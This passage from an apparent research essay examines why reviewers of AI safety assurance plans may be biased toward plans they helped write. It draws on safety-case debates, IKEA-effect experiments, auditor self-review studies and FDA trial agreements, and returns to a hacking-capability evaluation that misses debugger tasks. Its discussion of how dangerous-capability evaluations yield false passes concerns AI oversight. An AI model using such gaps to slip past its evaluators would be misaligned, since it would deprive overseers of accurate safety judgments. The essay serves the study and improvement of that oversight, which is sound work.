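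This null result means little for the overall score. Liu and colleagues designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25-point difference, but reviewers disagreed more than expected. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores puts the detectable difference at about 0.7 points. Even the smaller spread they had assumed would give about 0.6, so the target was optimistic from the start. The frozen chart had lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points. If every reviewer had refused to change anything, the trial would have had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

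The score for strength of evidence is more informative, because the chart bore directly on it. Before revision, a randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the working chart had a 64% chance of giving a higher score than one who had seen the frozen chart, counting ties as half. After revision, the figure was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 59%. The interval excludes the original 64%, so reviewers did respond to the correction, but partial anchoring is still possible.

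The trial therefore gives some reason to think that reviewers who have submitted a score can still accept a plain correction. A reviewer judging their own plan is in a harder position. The peer reviewers had not written the paper, and nobody was to blame for the fault. They also had no audience, and Liu et al. note that reviewers might defend their first opinion more strongly if colleagues could see them change it. The correction left little to argue about, whereas the debugger report requires a judgment about how much a margin of five tasks matters. The new evidence also made the paper look better, while a plan reviewer has to accept that something they approved is worse than they thought.

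### Questions the plan never asked

A reviewer can search diligently, weigh every result fairly and still pass an inadequate plan if nobody has run the test that would reveal the problem. The reviewer at 4:1 odds then stays at 80% because they see no contrary finding. The developer's results don't help, since a score of 7 out of 40 on tasks without a debugger is almost no evidence of what the model can do with one.

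Whoever wrote the plan is badly placed to notice a gap in its tasks. They chose the tasks based on what they thought mattered in a cyberattack, and will probably rely on the same ideas when judging whether the tasks were enough. They can miss the gap without wanting to defend the plan, and a newcomer who works through the plan item by item could miss it too.

The experiment proposed earlier gives every reviewer the debugger report, so it tests only how they weigh evidence they already have. To study omissions, researchers would have to withhold the report and count how many writers and non-writers ask about debuggers unprompted.

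### The dispute over safety cases

Safety engineers have argued for years about a similar problem with safety cases. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the criticism that a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is safe enough, which encourages people to look for support and overlook contrary information. Writing the case only after development makes this worse, because there is then more pressure to show that the system is safe.

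The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and that a competent one would have prevented the loss. He also warned that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. One disaster can't show how often bias causes safety cases to fail.

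Leveson's criticism applies mainly to the author, who decides what to argue and which evidence to collect. Her remedy also involves the reviewer, since she wants certification to focus on trying to show that the system is unsafe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by British safety practitioners, accepts much of her criticism but objects that looking only for danger could replace one bias with another. It recommends that the case describe both the safe and unsafe characteristics of the system.

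Some of the guidance's other warnings about bias are for authors, such as the one about people who spend months or years on a case and then dismiss a growing number of failures in service. Its warning about disconfirmation bias applies to everyone involved, including reviewers. People with this bias scrutinise unwelcome evidence but accept welcome evidence unexamined. Schultze and colleagues measured something close to this in their students.

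In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins partly defend the practice. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, consisting mostly of interviews and accounts of individual projects.

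Habli and colleagues also argue that safety cases should be compared with other ways of assuring safety. These alternatives may share the fault that Leveson finds in safety cases. One alternative they propose to study is a hazard log showing that all risks are low or tolerable, and someone compiling it could be just as eager to reach a favourable conclusion. A controlled comparison would be expensive because a company would have to assure the same system twice, so they think detailed case studies of real projects are more practical. Until someone does such studies, both Leveson's charge and the claim that safety cases are worth their cost remain plausible but largely untested.

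Part of the problem may come from how authors write the argument down. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical products, refers to some evidence that this notation leads to confirmation bias because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects the argument's structure. A one-sided diagram might mislead a reviewer, or its gaps might be easier to see than in a long text, but finding out would require an experiment on people reading arguments rather than writing them.

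Hawkins believes the solution is to change how people build the case, and that new notations are unnecessary. Under his method, the author develops one level of the argument, then looks for challenges and deals with them before starting the next level. In his example, the author proposes that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use because its design controls the hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and tests that claim before building on it.

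A challenge can be a rebuttal, which is evidence that the claim is false, or an undercutting challenge, which shows only that the argument fails to support the claim. In the hacking example, evidence that novices had used the model to break into a power station would be a rebuttal. The debugger report is an undercutting challenge, because it weakens the link between the 40 tasks and real attacks without showing that the model is dangerous. A committed reviewer may find undercutting evidence easier to set aside, since they can truthfully say that nobody has shown the system to be unsafe. But such evidence can show that the plan is inadequate even when the system turns out to be harmless.

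The method could also help with omissions if authors challenge the list of hazards as well as the claims about each one. The pump argument covers the hazards in the project's hazard log, so a hazard missing from the log would have no claim for anyone to challenge. Hawkins illustrates the method with the pump but does not test whether it reduces bias.

Most of this advice is for authors, and Hawkins places independent review after the author has searched for challenges. But the reviewer who proposed the 40 tasks and the pass mark did part of the author's work, so the warnings about authors apply to the reviewer too.

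## Why people overvalue plans they made

The reviewer who proposed the 40 hacking tasks might have overrated them as soon as they finished the list, before the developer had tested any model. One possible explanation is the ownership effect, the tendency to value a thing more because you made it or regard it as yours. Self-justification can't explain the overrating, because the reviewer had no mistake to defend yet. The ownership effect could do harm earlier than escalation does, since someone has to approve the plan before the tests begin.

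### Boxes, origami and Lego

The best-known evidence concerns cheap objects. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had 52 people at an American university either assemble a plain IKEA storage box or inspect one already assembled. Each person then bid on the box. If the bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, the person bought the box, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, and the others bid $0.48.

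The experimenters randomly selected who would build the box, and the builders could not choose or customise it. An initial preference for the box therefore can't explain their higher bids, although initial preferences could explain many escalation results.

People can pay extra for something they made without misjudging it, though, just as they can for a souvenir. A biased reviewer has a false belief about how good the plan is, and the second experiment comes closer to showing that kind of error. Participants folded a paper frog or crane and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for pieces by experienced folders. The researchers then asked 14 more students to fold cranes, bid on them and estimate what the average student at their university would bid. They bid 19 cents and expected others to bid 21. If outsiders valued these cranes as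 they had valued the earlier pieces, the makers' estimate was about four times too high. The sample was very small, but a reviewer who made the same mistake would sincerely expect outside experts to approve of the plan.

Norton and colleagues argue that labour raises value only when it succeeds. They gave 118 students Lego sets and asked them to bid on their own set and a partner's. Students who had built their set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for the partner's. Those who had built their set and then taken it apart bid $0.43 for it and $0.29 for the partner's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The students who dismantled their sets had spent the most time handling them, so contact alone probably doesn't explain the builders' high bids.

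In the last experiment, 39 people worked on the IKEA box, but the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, compared with $0.59 for those who were stopped. Part of that gap may simply reflect a preference for a finished box. The finishers bid nearly twice as much as the builders in the first experiment, which suggests that the exact amounts in these small samples mean little.

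### Later replications

In *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) repeated the main comparison with 103 German students and loom-band bracelets. They also asked the students how strongly they felt the bracelet was theirs. Barth (2019) reprints the study with its full results in *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*.

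| What the student did | Average bid | Felt ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a ready-made bracelet and wrote about it | €0.29 | 1.58 |
| Made a bracelet | €1.65 | 3.77 |
| Made one that a company might produce | €2.06 | 4.04 |
| Started one that a company might produce, but had to stop halfway | €1.53 | 2.93 |
| Made one that a company might produce, then took it apart | €0.66 | 2.71 |

Making the bracelet raised bids, and taking it apart lowered them again. Stopping halfway did not lower them significantly, but with about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate drop. The evidence that unfinished work loses its appeal is therefore weaker than the evidence that destroyed work does. It would be unwise to rely on it, for example by having reviewers leave the last clauses of a plan to someone else.

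Sarstedt and colleagues attributed roughly €0.76 of the €1.36 difference between the first two groups to feelings of ownership, and essentially none of it to pride. But within the groups, students who felt more ownership bid more if they had simply made a bracelet (a correlation of about 0.6) and tended to bid less if a company might produce their bracelet (about −0.3). Each group had only 19 members, so neither correlation is precise, but together they leave it uncertain whether feeling ownership causes the higher bids.

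Experiments with children raise the same doubt. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022) had 128 five- and six-year-olds in Britain and India build foam monster puppets. The children valued a puppet by dividing ten coins between it and another toy. They raised their valuation of a puppet they had built by about one coin, but did not raise it for an identical puppet. According to *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023), Marsh had earlier found that children of this age showed the effect however much effort the task took, and that feelings of ownership alone did not explain it.

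People may overvalue something merely because they believe they made it. In *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain*, participants designed some shoes and watched other shoes being designed, then often misremembered which ones they had designed. They came to value the shoes they believed they had created more highly, even though they had not rated those shoes especially highly at the start. After months of joint drafting, a reviewer may well be unsure who suggested a particular test, and could favour it because they wrongly remember suggesting it.

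### Feeling that an idea is one's own

Management researchers use the term psychological ownership for the feeling that something, or part of it, is "mine", whether or not the person has any legal claim to it. *The State of Psychological Ownership*, by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, applies the term to immaterial things as well as objects, so it can cover an assurance plan, which is mostly ideas. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, gives the example of young children who believe a nursery rhyme is theirs because they heard it first, and that nobody else may sing it without permission. At work, the paper says, people can come to feel they own things such as ideas and the programmes they have put in place.

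In this theory, people come to feel that something is theirs when they control it, know it intimately, or invest themselves in it. A reviewer who helps write a plan may do all three, though drafting is only one way to do them. *Owning what one did not make*, an article on creative work with AI, argues that specifying, selecting or editing can also produce ownership when those decisions shape the result. The survey *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) concludes that rejecting bad drafts can help people feel that the work is theirs. Some respondents described working out what they wanted by seeing where an AI draft went wrong.

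Under the British rule, an assessor may object to a passage but should not rewrite it. A reviewer who sends back four task sets and accepts the fifth has written nothing, yet may know the fifth better than anyone and feel responsible for its shape. The rule may still limit reviewers' bias toward plans they helped make, but nobody has shown that feelings of ownership begin only when a reviewer starts rewriting.

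People can also feel ownership without doing much work. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with AI-generated apps intended to help people change their behaviour. Participants felt the most ownership when the app fitted a profile they had supplied. Letting them help write the app as well made the task more demanding and lowered their sense of ownership. The researchers suggest that participants recognised themselves in the tailored app. If that applies to plans, a developer who builds a plan around a reviewer's published views could create some of the same attachment without the reviewer helping to draft it.

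### Adding to an idea and cutting it

In two experiments reported in *Blind in one eye*, Baer and Brown (2012) found that feeling ownership of an idea made people more willing to adopt suggestions that expanded it and less willing to adopt suggestions that shrank it. In the second experiment, they linked this pattern to a sense of personal loss and the negative emotions that followed.

Unlike owners, people who were only minimally invested in an idea accepted cuts more readily and turned down additions, according to *Let it go!* (2012), Washington University in St. Louis' account of the research. So a general liking for more over less doesn't fully explain the owners' preference.

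This is the most useful finding for plan review because it predicts how a biased reviewer would behave as well as how highly they would rate the plan. Such a reviewer might thank the outside team for the debugger report, propose ten new tasks and believe that they had fully accepted the criticism. An observer who counted how many suggestions the reviewer accepted would conclude that the reviewer was very open to criticism.

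### How far this carries over to reviewers

Bidding on a bracelet is very different from judging a safety plan. *Ownership Effect Can Be a Result of Other-Derogation* describes what may be the closest parallel, an experiment by De Dreu and van Knippenberg in which people put a higher price on their own arguments than on very similar arguments belonging to others. A plan consists partly of arguments, but pricing an argument is not the same as judging whether it is sound.

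The stakes in the experiments were also tiny. Norton and colleagues suspected that the effect extends to expensive things, such as a homeowner's badly laid brick path, but left that for others to test. A reviewer puts far more work into a plan than a student puts into a box, which might strengthen the attachment. But a false pass could do serious harm, which gives the reviewer a reason to resist that attachment.

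The biggest difference between reviewers and the origami makers is that reviewers have a professional duty to find fault. A reviewer who has to list a plan's weaknesses might correct an inflated first impression, or might list weaknesses mainly in the parts other people wrote. Experiments on consumers can't show which happens, but researchers could find out by testing reviewers directly.

### Telling ownership from escalation

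The two explanations predict different behaviour in several situations.

| Situation | If ownership causes the bias | If escalation causes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| No bad news has arrived | Writers already rate the plan too highly | Writers and non-writers rate it about equally |
| A reviewer signed the plan but drafted none of it | Less bias than in someone who drafted it | Bias once the plan runs into trouble |
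| Several people wrote the plan | Reviewers favour their own clauses | Reviewers defend everything they approved |
| Someone proposes extra tests | Writers welcome them | Writers resist if the tests would expose a mistake |

Timing is the easiest difference to check, because researchers can collect ratings before the debugger report arrives. To stop writers' honest preference for the tasks they picked from distorting those ratings, researchers could follow the example of the IKEA box and give writers a fixed list of tasks to write the plan around, so that they contribute labour but no choices.

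To test whether writers favor the particular clauses they wrote, researchers could divide a plan into eight clauses, randomly assign two to each writer, and have everyone rate all eight. They would then compare each clause's ratings from its writers with those from everyone else. Because each reviewer rates both their own work and other people's, differences between strict and lenient reviewers largely cancel out, so the study should need fewer people than one that compares separate groups. If the bias is limited to people's own clauses, joint drafting would help, since each writer could judge the others' clauses with some detachment. It would not help much with the missing debugger tasks, because no one's clause included them.

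If ownership comes from labour, the bias should also grow with the share of the plan that a reviewer drafted. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people rated their ownership at 6.19 on average for text they wrote alone and about 4.6 for text they wrote with AI. But requiring prompts of 200 words instead of 150 made no significant difference to ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the ratio of human to AI text does matter. These studies measured how people felt about the text, not whether they misjudged its quality.

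Norton and colleagues suggested that people might overvalue something less if they shared the work of making it. Marsh and colleagues expected the same of the British children, but found that children who had built half a puppet overvalued it about as much as children who had built a whole one. If reviewers behave like those children, limiting how much of the plan they draft would do little to reduce their bias towards it.

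The prediction about additions has the most serious consequences for safety. In the hacking example, the model solved 7 of the 40 tasks, below the danger threshold of 12, or 30%. Suppose the reviewer responds to the debugger report by adding ten tasks that provide a debugger and raising the threshold in proportion, to 15 out of 50. The model solves 6 of the new tasks, for a total of 13, so it passes again. But it solved 60% of the only tasks that provide the tools real attackers use, twice the rate the plan treats as dangerous. A reviewer willing to scrap the original 40 tasks would have failed the model.

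## What studies of auditors show about reviewing one's own work

Auditors are accountants who check whether a company's published accounts give a true picture of its finances. Unlike the people who bid on boxes and bracelets, they have a duty to judge fairly, and they regularly have to judge matters that they or their colleagues have judged before. Lawmakers have restricted some forms of this self-review, and researchers have run experiments on it with practising auditors, so auditing is the best-studied case of professionals reviewing their own work.

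### The self-review threat and the ban on designing systems

Jeffrey (1992), in *The Relation of Judgment, Personal Involvement, and Experience in the Audit*, points out that most audits are repeat engagements, with the same auditors returning each year. An auditor who accepted a doubtful figure last year may have to decide this year whether it was wrong. The profession's ethics codes use the term "self-review threat" for the danger that auditors will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work, their own or a colleague's, when the current audit relies on it. The codes list this threat separately from financial interest, familiarity with the client and intimidation by the client.

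American law is stricter when auditors would be checking something they built. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from designing or installing financial information systems for the companies they audit. A fault in such a system could corrupt the accounts, and an auditor who found it would have to report their own firm's mistake. But the Act lets a firm audit a company again after approving its previous accounts, although it limits how long one partner can lead the work.

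A reviewer who helped write an assurance plan is in much the same position as an auditor who designed the client's system, while a reviewer who only approved the plan and later reviews it again is more like an auditor returning for a second year. Most of the experiments study returning auditors, so they provide only indirect evidence about auditors who review systems they designed, the arrangement that the law bans.

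Regulators enforce the rules against auditors doing other work for their clients. *Auditor independence*, from The Dig, a newsletter critical of the large audit firms, reports that KPMG paid $8.2 million in 2014 to settle allegations that it had provided prohibited services, such as bookkeeping, to affiliates of companies it audited. *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, includes inspectors' observations about other work for audit clients.

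Some of the rules may soon change. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the PCAOB and the accountants' professional body each have their own rules. *Auditor Independence* (2024) compares making all three consistent with leaving most of the standard-setting to the professional body. In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that the PCAOB should rescind its rules and that the SEC would consider revising its own over the next year. Neither step would remove the ban on designing systems, because it is part of the Act.

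### Did designing systems lead to worse accounts?

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested the assumption behind the ban using fees that companies paid between 1995 and 2000, before the ban took effect. They compared companies that had restated their accounts (corrected figures already published) with similar companies that had not. Companies that restated had not paid their auditors significantly more for designing systems or internal audit work. Higher fees for tax services were associated with fewer restatements, while higher fees for a mixed group of unspecified services were associated with more.

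These results are evidence against a large self-review effect, but restatements are an awkward measure of it because they include only errors that someone has found and corrected. A biased auditor would find or report fewer errors. Suppose auditors designed the systems at 100 companies they audit, outsiders designed them at another 100, and ten systems in each group produce serious errors. If auditors expose the errors in eight of the outsiders' systems but only five of their own, the companies with auditor-designed systems will have fewer restatements and more undetected errors.

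Auditors may design good systems because they know what tends to go wrong in a company's accounts. Better systems could then offset some leniency in checking them. Approval rates for co-written plans are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a high rate could reflect better plans, more lenient review, or both. This is a good reason to look at experiments.

### Returning to one's own loan judgments

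Jeffrey tested directly whether responsibility for an earlier judgment affects a later one. In the experiment, 41 auditors evaluated bank loans, as they would when checking whether a bank had set aside enough money to cover loans that borrowers might not repay. Jeffrey varied how personally involved the auditors were in the earlier evaluations and compared auditors with different amounts of experience.

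Inexperienced auditors escalated their commitment to earlier judgments, and experience reduced the effect. This matched Jeffrey's prediction that inexperienced auditors would judge the loans more favourably than experienced ones when personal involvement was high, but that the two groups would not differ when it was low. Because Jeffrey controlled the level of involvement, the auditors' fees or friendships with a bank are unlikely to explain the result.

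But the sample was small. If the auditors split evenly into four groups of about ten, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. That is roughly three times the bias Schultze and colleagues found in their students' ratings of reports. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate its size, so Jeffrey's result is better evidence that escalation can occur among auditors than of how strong it usually is.

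Returning auditors also depend on what they remember. Tan (1995), in *Effects of Expectations, Prior Involvement, and Review Awareness*, studied how working on an earlier audit affects auditors' memory for evidence and their judgment. A reviewer who remembers why they chose the 40 hacking tasks but forgets their doubts at the time could defend the plan without consciously ignoring anything.

But doing the work can also improve a person's memory of its faults. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006) compared auditors who filled in a questionnaire about a company's controls with auditors who reviewed one that someone else had completed. Those who had filled it in remembered more of both the strengths and the weaknesses. Their risk assessments were also comparable to those of more senior managers at the same firm. These auditors had documented controls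 that others designed, so they had no weaknesses of their own to excuse. Even so, replacing an involved reviewer with someone who has only read the file could lose useful knowledge.

### Seeing someone else's earlier opinion

An earlier verdict might influence a reviewer even if they had no part in it. In *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*, Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024) gave 175 auditors with less than a year's experience the accounts of an invented manufacturing company. The auditors imagined they were in charge of its audit and chose an opinion to issue. About half saw accounts that showed serious financial trouble, and the rest saw smaller losses that left the company's prospects unclear.

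The researchers also varied what the auditors learned about the previous year's opinion. The table shows how many then issued a favourable opinion, with or without a paragraph drawing attention to a concern.

| Previous year's opinion | Favourable opinions, unclear accounts | Favourable opinions, poor accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 63% | 36% |
| Clean | 72% | 50% |
| Clean, with a paragraph of concern | 56% | 30% |
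| Doubt about the company's survival | 29% | 25% |

When a company's accounts were unclear, auditors were much less likely to give a favourable opinion if the previous opinion had included doubts about the company's survival than if it had been clean (p = 0.003). When the accounts were poor, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

The risk of a false pass depends on whether a favourable earlier opinion makes the next one too favourable. Across both sets of accounts, 28 of 45 auditors (62%) who saw a clean earlier opinion gave a favourable opinion themselves, compared with 20 of 41 (49%) who saw no earlier opinion. This difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The worst earlier opinion had the clearest influence, and it made auditors harsher.

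That influence may not have been a bias. The previous auditor could have known things the accounts did not show, so a successor might reasonably take their doubts seriously. Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues argue that the earlier opinion should be irrelevant because auditors should rely on the accounts. But their participants spent less than a minute on average reading each financial statement, and people with so little time have good reason to use a colleague's conclusion.

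The researchers then tested whether experience reduces the influence of an earlier opinion, using 83 auditors and only the unclear accounts. Among those who saw the opinion doubting the company's survival, 6 of 7 auditors with less than a year's experience gave an unfavourable opinion, as did 9 of 10 with one to three years. Neither of the two more senior auditors did. Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues concluded that experience reduces this influence, but two senior auditors are far too few to show that.

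The study's overall test of whether the influence depended on experience also found no significant effect (p = 0.627). The senior auditors were more favourable in general, with 16 of 20 issuing a favourable opinion compared with 31 of 63 junior auditors. Jeffrey's small experiment therefore remains the better evidence that experience protects auditors.

*The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism* describes an experiment on whether people rely too heavily on earlier judgments from their own side. Whether a judgment came from participants' own group or from a competitor did not significantly affect how much they disagreed with it, but it did affect their confidence. The hypothesis was that a judgment from their own group could make people more confident.

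If that happens to reviewers, a colleague's approval of a plan could do harm even when it doesn't change a reviewer's first verdict, because a more confident reviewer needs stronger evidence to change their mind when a problem emerges. Forming an expectation before seeing the earlier judgment did not change participants' confidence. It did make them disagree with that judgment more, which helps only if the judgment was wrong.

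### Reusing last year's tests

In the auditing experiment closest to plan review, Fay, Jenkins and Popova (2015, *Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk*) asked 64 practising auditors to plan how they would look for fraud. Those who knew which tests the audit team had used the year before anchored on that strategy, while the others concentrated on areas generally known to be risky and on their firm's standard procedures. In high-risk audits, auditors who did not know the earlier tests were also more likely to want advice from a forensic specialist.

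A reviewer can anchor on the original tests in this way without taking pride in them. The hacking reviewer could respond to the debugger report by designing more tasks much like the first 40, because those are the tasks that come to mind. A colleague who had never seen the plan might instead consult a security specialist, who would probably mention debuggers. But if the colleague relied on a standard checklist, they would notice the gap only if debuggers were on it.

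The experiment compared how auditors planned their tests and did not measure how much fraud those tests would have caught. Last year's strategy may have been good, in which case keeping most of it would be sensible.

### Can honest auditors be biased by their clients?

Outside an experiment, an auditor who goes easy on last year's accounts may be protecting their income as well as their earlier judgment. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) makes the best-known argument about how depending on clients for income affects honest auditors. Accounting rules leave a lot of room for interpretation, and people tend to read ambiguous facts in their own favor while sincerely believing they are being fair. An auditor who wants to keep a client can therefore approve bad accounts without deciding to do anything wrong. On this view, punishing fraud does little good,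 because auditors who believe they are being fair see no reason to change.

Bazerman and colleagues also warn of escalation, in which an auditor who innocently accepted small errors may begin to hide them deliberately. Suppose a company overstates the value of its stock by another $1 million every year, and the auditor considers each increase too small to matter. By the fourth year the accounts are wrong by $4 million, and an auditor who insists on a correction may have to explain accepting the first $3 million.

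Auditors also have strong reasons to be tough. Jeffrey notes that investors have sued auditors over misleading accounts and that the SEC has censured audit firms. Fear of being sued should make auditors more careful the first time they judge a figure. But it could also make them less willing to correct a mistake later, because the correction gives investors evidence that the auditor made one.

Another reply is that a strong bias should visibly harm companies' accounts, and Kinney and colleagues found no significant sign of such harm linked to fees for designing systems. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that any additional work for a client corrupts an audit. It is less relevant to the basic relationship between auditor and client, because companies pay for the audit itself whether or not they buy anything else. Jeffrey's results also give the profession some support, since they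 suggest that experienced auditors can resist a bias that inexperienced ones show.

Koch and Salterio (2017), in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, tested the related idea of motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. The Smith School of Business reports that the more affinity highly experienced auditors had for a client, the smaller the adjustments (corrections to the client's accounts) they proposed. Explicit pressure from the client also led to smaller adjustments than weaker, implicit pressure, although the researchers found a tipping point.

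The size of these adjustments matters for the quality of the accounts. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* that when companies declined to make the corrections their auditors proposed, their accounts were more likely to contain material misstatements (errors large enough to matter to investors).

Affinity for a client or pressure from it can make an auditor lenient even when the auditor has no earlier judgment to defend, so leniency among returning auditors does not prove commitment to their past work. *The effects of prior auditor involvement and client pressure* (Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde, 2011) examines how prior involvement and client pressure affect the adjustments auditors propose. Separating the two effects requires comparing four groups of auditors. The figures below are invented to illustrate that comparison.

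| | No client pressure | Client pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not involved in the earlier audit** | $10 million adjustment | $7 million adjustment |
| **Involved in the earlier audit** | $8 million adjustment | $5 million adjustment |

In this example, involvement reduces the adjustment by $2 million whether or not the client applies pressure. Paying auditors from an independent fund might remove the $3 million effect of pressure but would leave the $2 million effect of involvement. If auditors who faced both influences proposed an adjustment of only $2 million, the two would be reinforcing each other, perhaps because clients can remind auditors that they accepted the same figure last year. Protecting reviewers from pressure would then also reduce the harm done by their commitment.

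Many AI reviewers face some version of both influences, client pressure and prior involvement. An outside research group may depend on a developer for money and for access to its models, and a developer that dislikes a verdict can point out that the reviewer proposed the test. A government regulator does not depend on the developer for business, so the experiments on client pressure apply to it less directly than those on prior involvement.

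### From judging accounts to judging a plan

Auditors usually revisit judgments about facts, such as whether a borrower can repay a loan, while a plan reviewer revisits a judgment about whether a set of tests would reveal danger. Plan reviewers therefore learn less often that they were wrong. Jeffrey expected experience to help auditors partly because they see many loans and get feedback on their decisions. Auditors can find out whether a borrower repaid, but an inadequate safety plan can go unnoticed for years if nothing bad happens.

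Suppose an auditor approves 200 loans a year and 3% of them fail, so the auditor learns of six mistakes a year. Suppose also that a plan reviewer approves four plans a year and one of them is inadequate. If outsiders discover only one in five of those mistakes, the reviewer learns of one every five years. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer could plausibly get less feedback in a whole career in AI safety than an auditor gets in their first year. Years of experience alone are therefore a poor reason to trust reviewers with their own plans.

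Auditors can also change their minds with less embarrassment. An auditor who approved a loan last year can say, often truthfully, that the borrower's business has since got worse. The hacking reviewer cannot say that circumstances changed, because real attackers were already using debuggers when the reviewer chose the tasks. This could make plan reviewers more defensive than the auditors in Jeffrey's experiment. A reviewer whose test became inadequate only because someone later invented a better tool can more easily reject the plan, since they don't have to admit it was a mistake at the time.

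Some of these differences don't apply to Plumlee's study of control systems, because its auditors judged something they had designed, but Church and Schneider did not find the same leniency. The ban on designing systems is therefore based more on caution than on a measured bias. A company loses relatively little from the ban when it can hire another accounting firm to build its system, but an AI developer may find it much harder to replace the advice of a reviewer who knows how to test a dangerous capability.

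## Two drug-approval cases in which the regulator helped shape the evidence

American law bars audit firms from designing financial systems for the companies they audit, but it gives drug companies the right to meet the FDA and discuss the design of a trial that the agency will later judge. In two well-documented cases, FDA officials helped shape the evidence for a drug. In one they later turned against that evidence, and in the other they approved the drug over the objections of colleagues and outside advisers.

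### How the FDA agrees to a trial in advance

A special protocol assessment is the FDA's procedure for agreeing a trial's design in advance. Reviewers examine the trial's plan, or protocol, and focus on critical elements such as which patients can take part, what dose they receive, how the company will analyse the results, and which outcome, or endpoint, will decide whether the drug worked. They aim to reply within 45 days.

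Reviewers may also suggest improvements. For example, if an FDA committee dislikes the design of a planned study of whether a drug causes cancer in animals, it can propose a different one. The company secures an agreement by adopting that design, so the FDA has helped write the plan. A company that fails to reach agreement can revise the protocol, or run the trial anyway and let the FDA judge the results in the ordinary way.

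Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the agreement if the company consents in writing. Otherwise it needs a substantial scientific issue, of which the FDA gives several examples:

- data that cast doubt on whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients
- new safety concerns about the drug or its class
- a major shift in how doctors diagnose or manage the disease
- false or missing information in the company's request

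The agency is also free of the agreement if the company makes substantive changes to the protocol without its consent.

By law, the director of the reviewing division, which made the agreement, decides whether to withdraw it. If commitment biases reviewers, it should affect these directors most. Some checks apply to the director, who must explain the decision and offer the company a meeting, can consult outside experts first, and may face an appeal to more senior officials.

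The FDA rarely withdraws agreements. In the sworn *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a senior FDA official stated that the agency had withdrawn only ten of about 1,000 agreements in the previous seven years. The FDA's guidance reports that, from 1997 to 2016, the agency withdrew fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements.

The FDA attributes the low rate of withdrawals to its careful reviews and to its awareness of how serious a withdrawal is. Reluctance to admit mistakes would also produce a low rate. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 1,000 agreements were undermined by later evidence. If 12 were, withdrawing ten would be a good record, but if 50 were, the agency would have left 40 unsound agreements in place.

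### Amarin's fish-oil drug

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil ingredient that lowers triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood). The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high triglyceride levels. Amarin also wanted to market it for people with moderately high levels who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs.

The main reason to treat this second group is to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Counting those events takes years, so in July 2009 the FDA and Amarin agreed on a trial called ANCHOR, with triglyceride levels as the endpoint. Triglyceride levels were a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

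According to Amarin's *Complaint* in its 2015 lawsuit against the FDA, the agency required the company to enrol half the patients for a second trial, REDUCE-IT, before applying for approval. That trial would count cardiovascular events directly. Amarin said meeting this condition cost more than $100 million and caused a delay of over 16 months.

ANCHOR met all its agreed endpoints. Meanwhile, researchers had tested other triglyceride-lowering drugs in three trials that did count cardiovascular events. In each trial, adding the drug to a statin improved patients' blood fats but did not significantly reduce the number of events.

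| Results announced | Trial | Drug added to a statin | What the FDA did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | ACCORD-Lipid | Fenofibrate | Reaffirmed its agreement with Amarin in May 2010 |
| December 2011 | AIM-HIGH (3,414 patients) | Niacin | Added the results to the niacin label and waited for a larger trial |
| March 2013 | HPS2-THRIVE (25,673 patients) | Niacin, with a second drug to prevent flushing | Consulted outside advisers, then withdrew the agreement |

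On 16 October 2013 the FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether it should approve the new use before REDUCE-IT finished. The committee voted 9 to 2 against. Thirteen days later the agency withdrew its agreement, and in April 2015 it refused to approve the new use without evidence that Vascepa reduced cardiovascular events.

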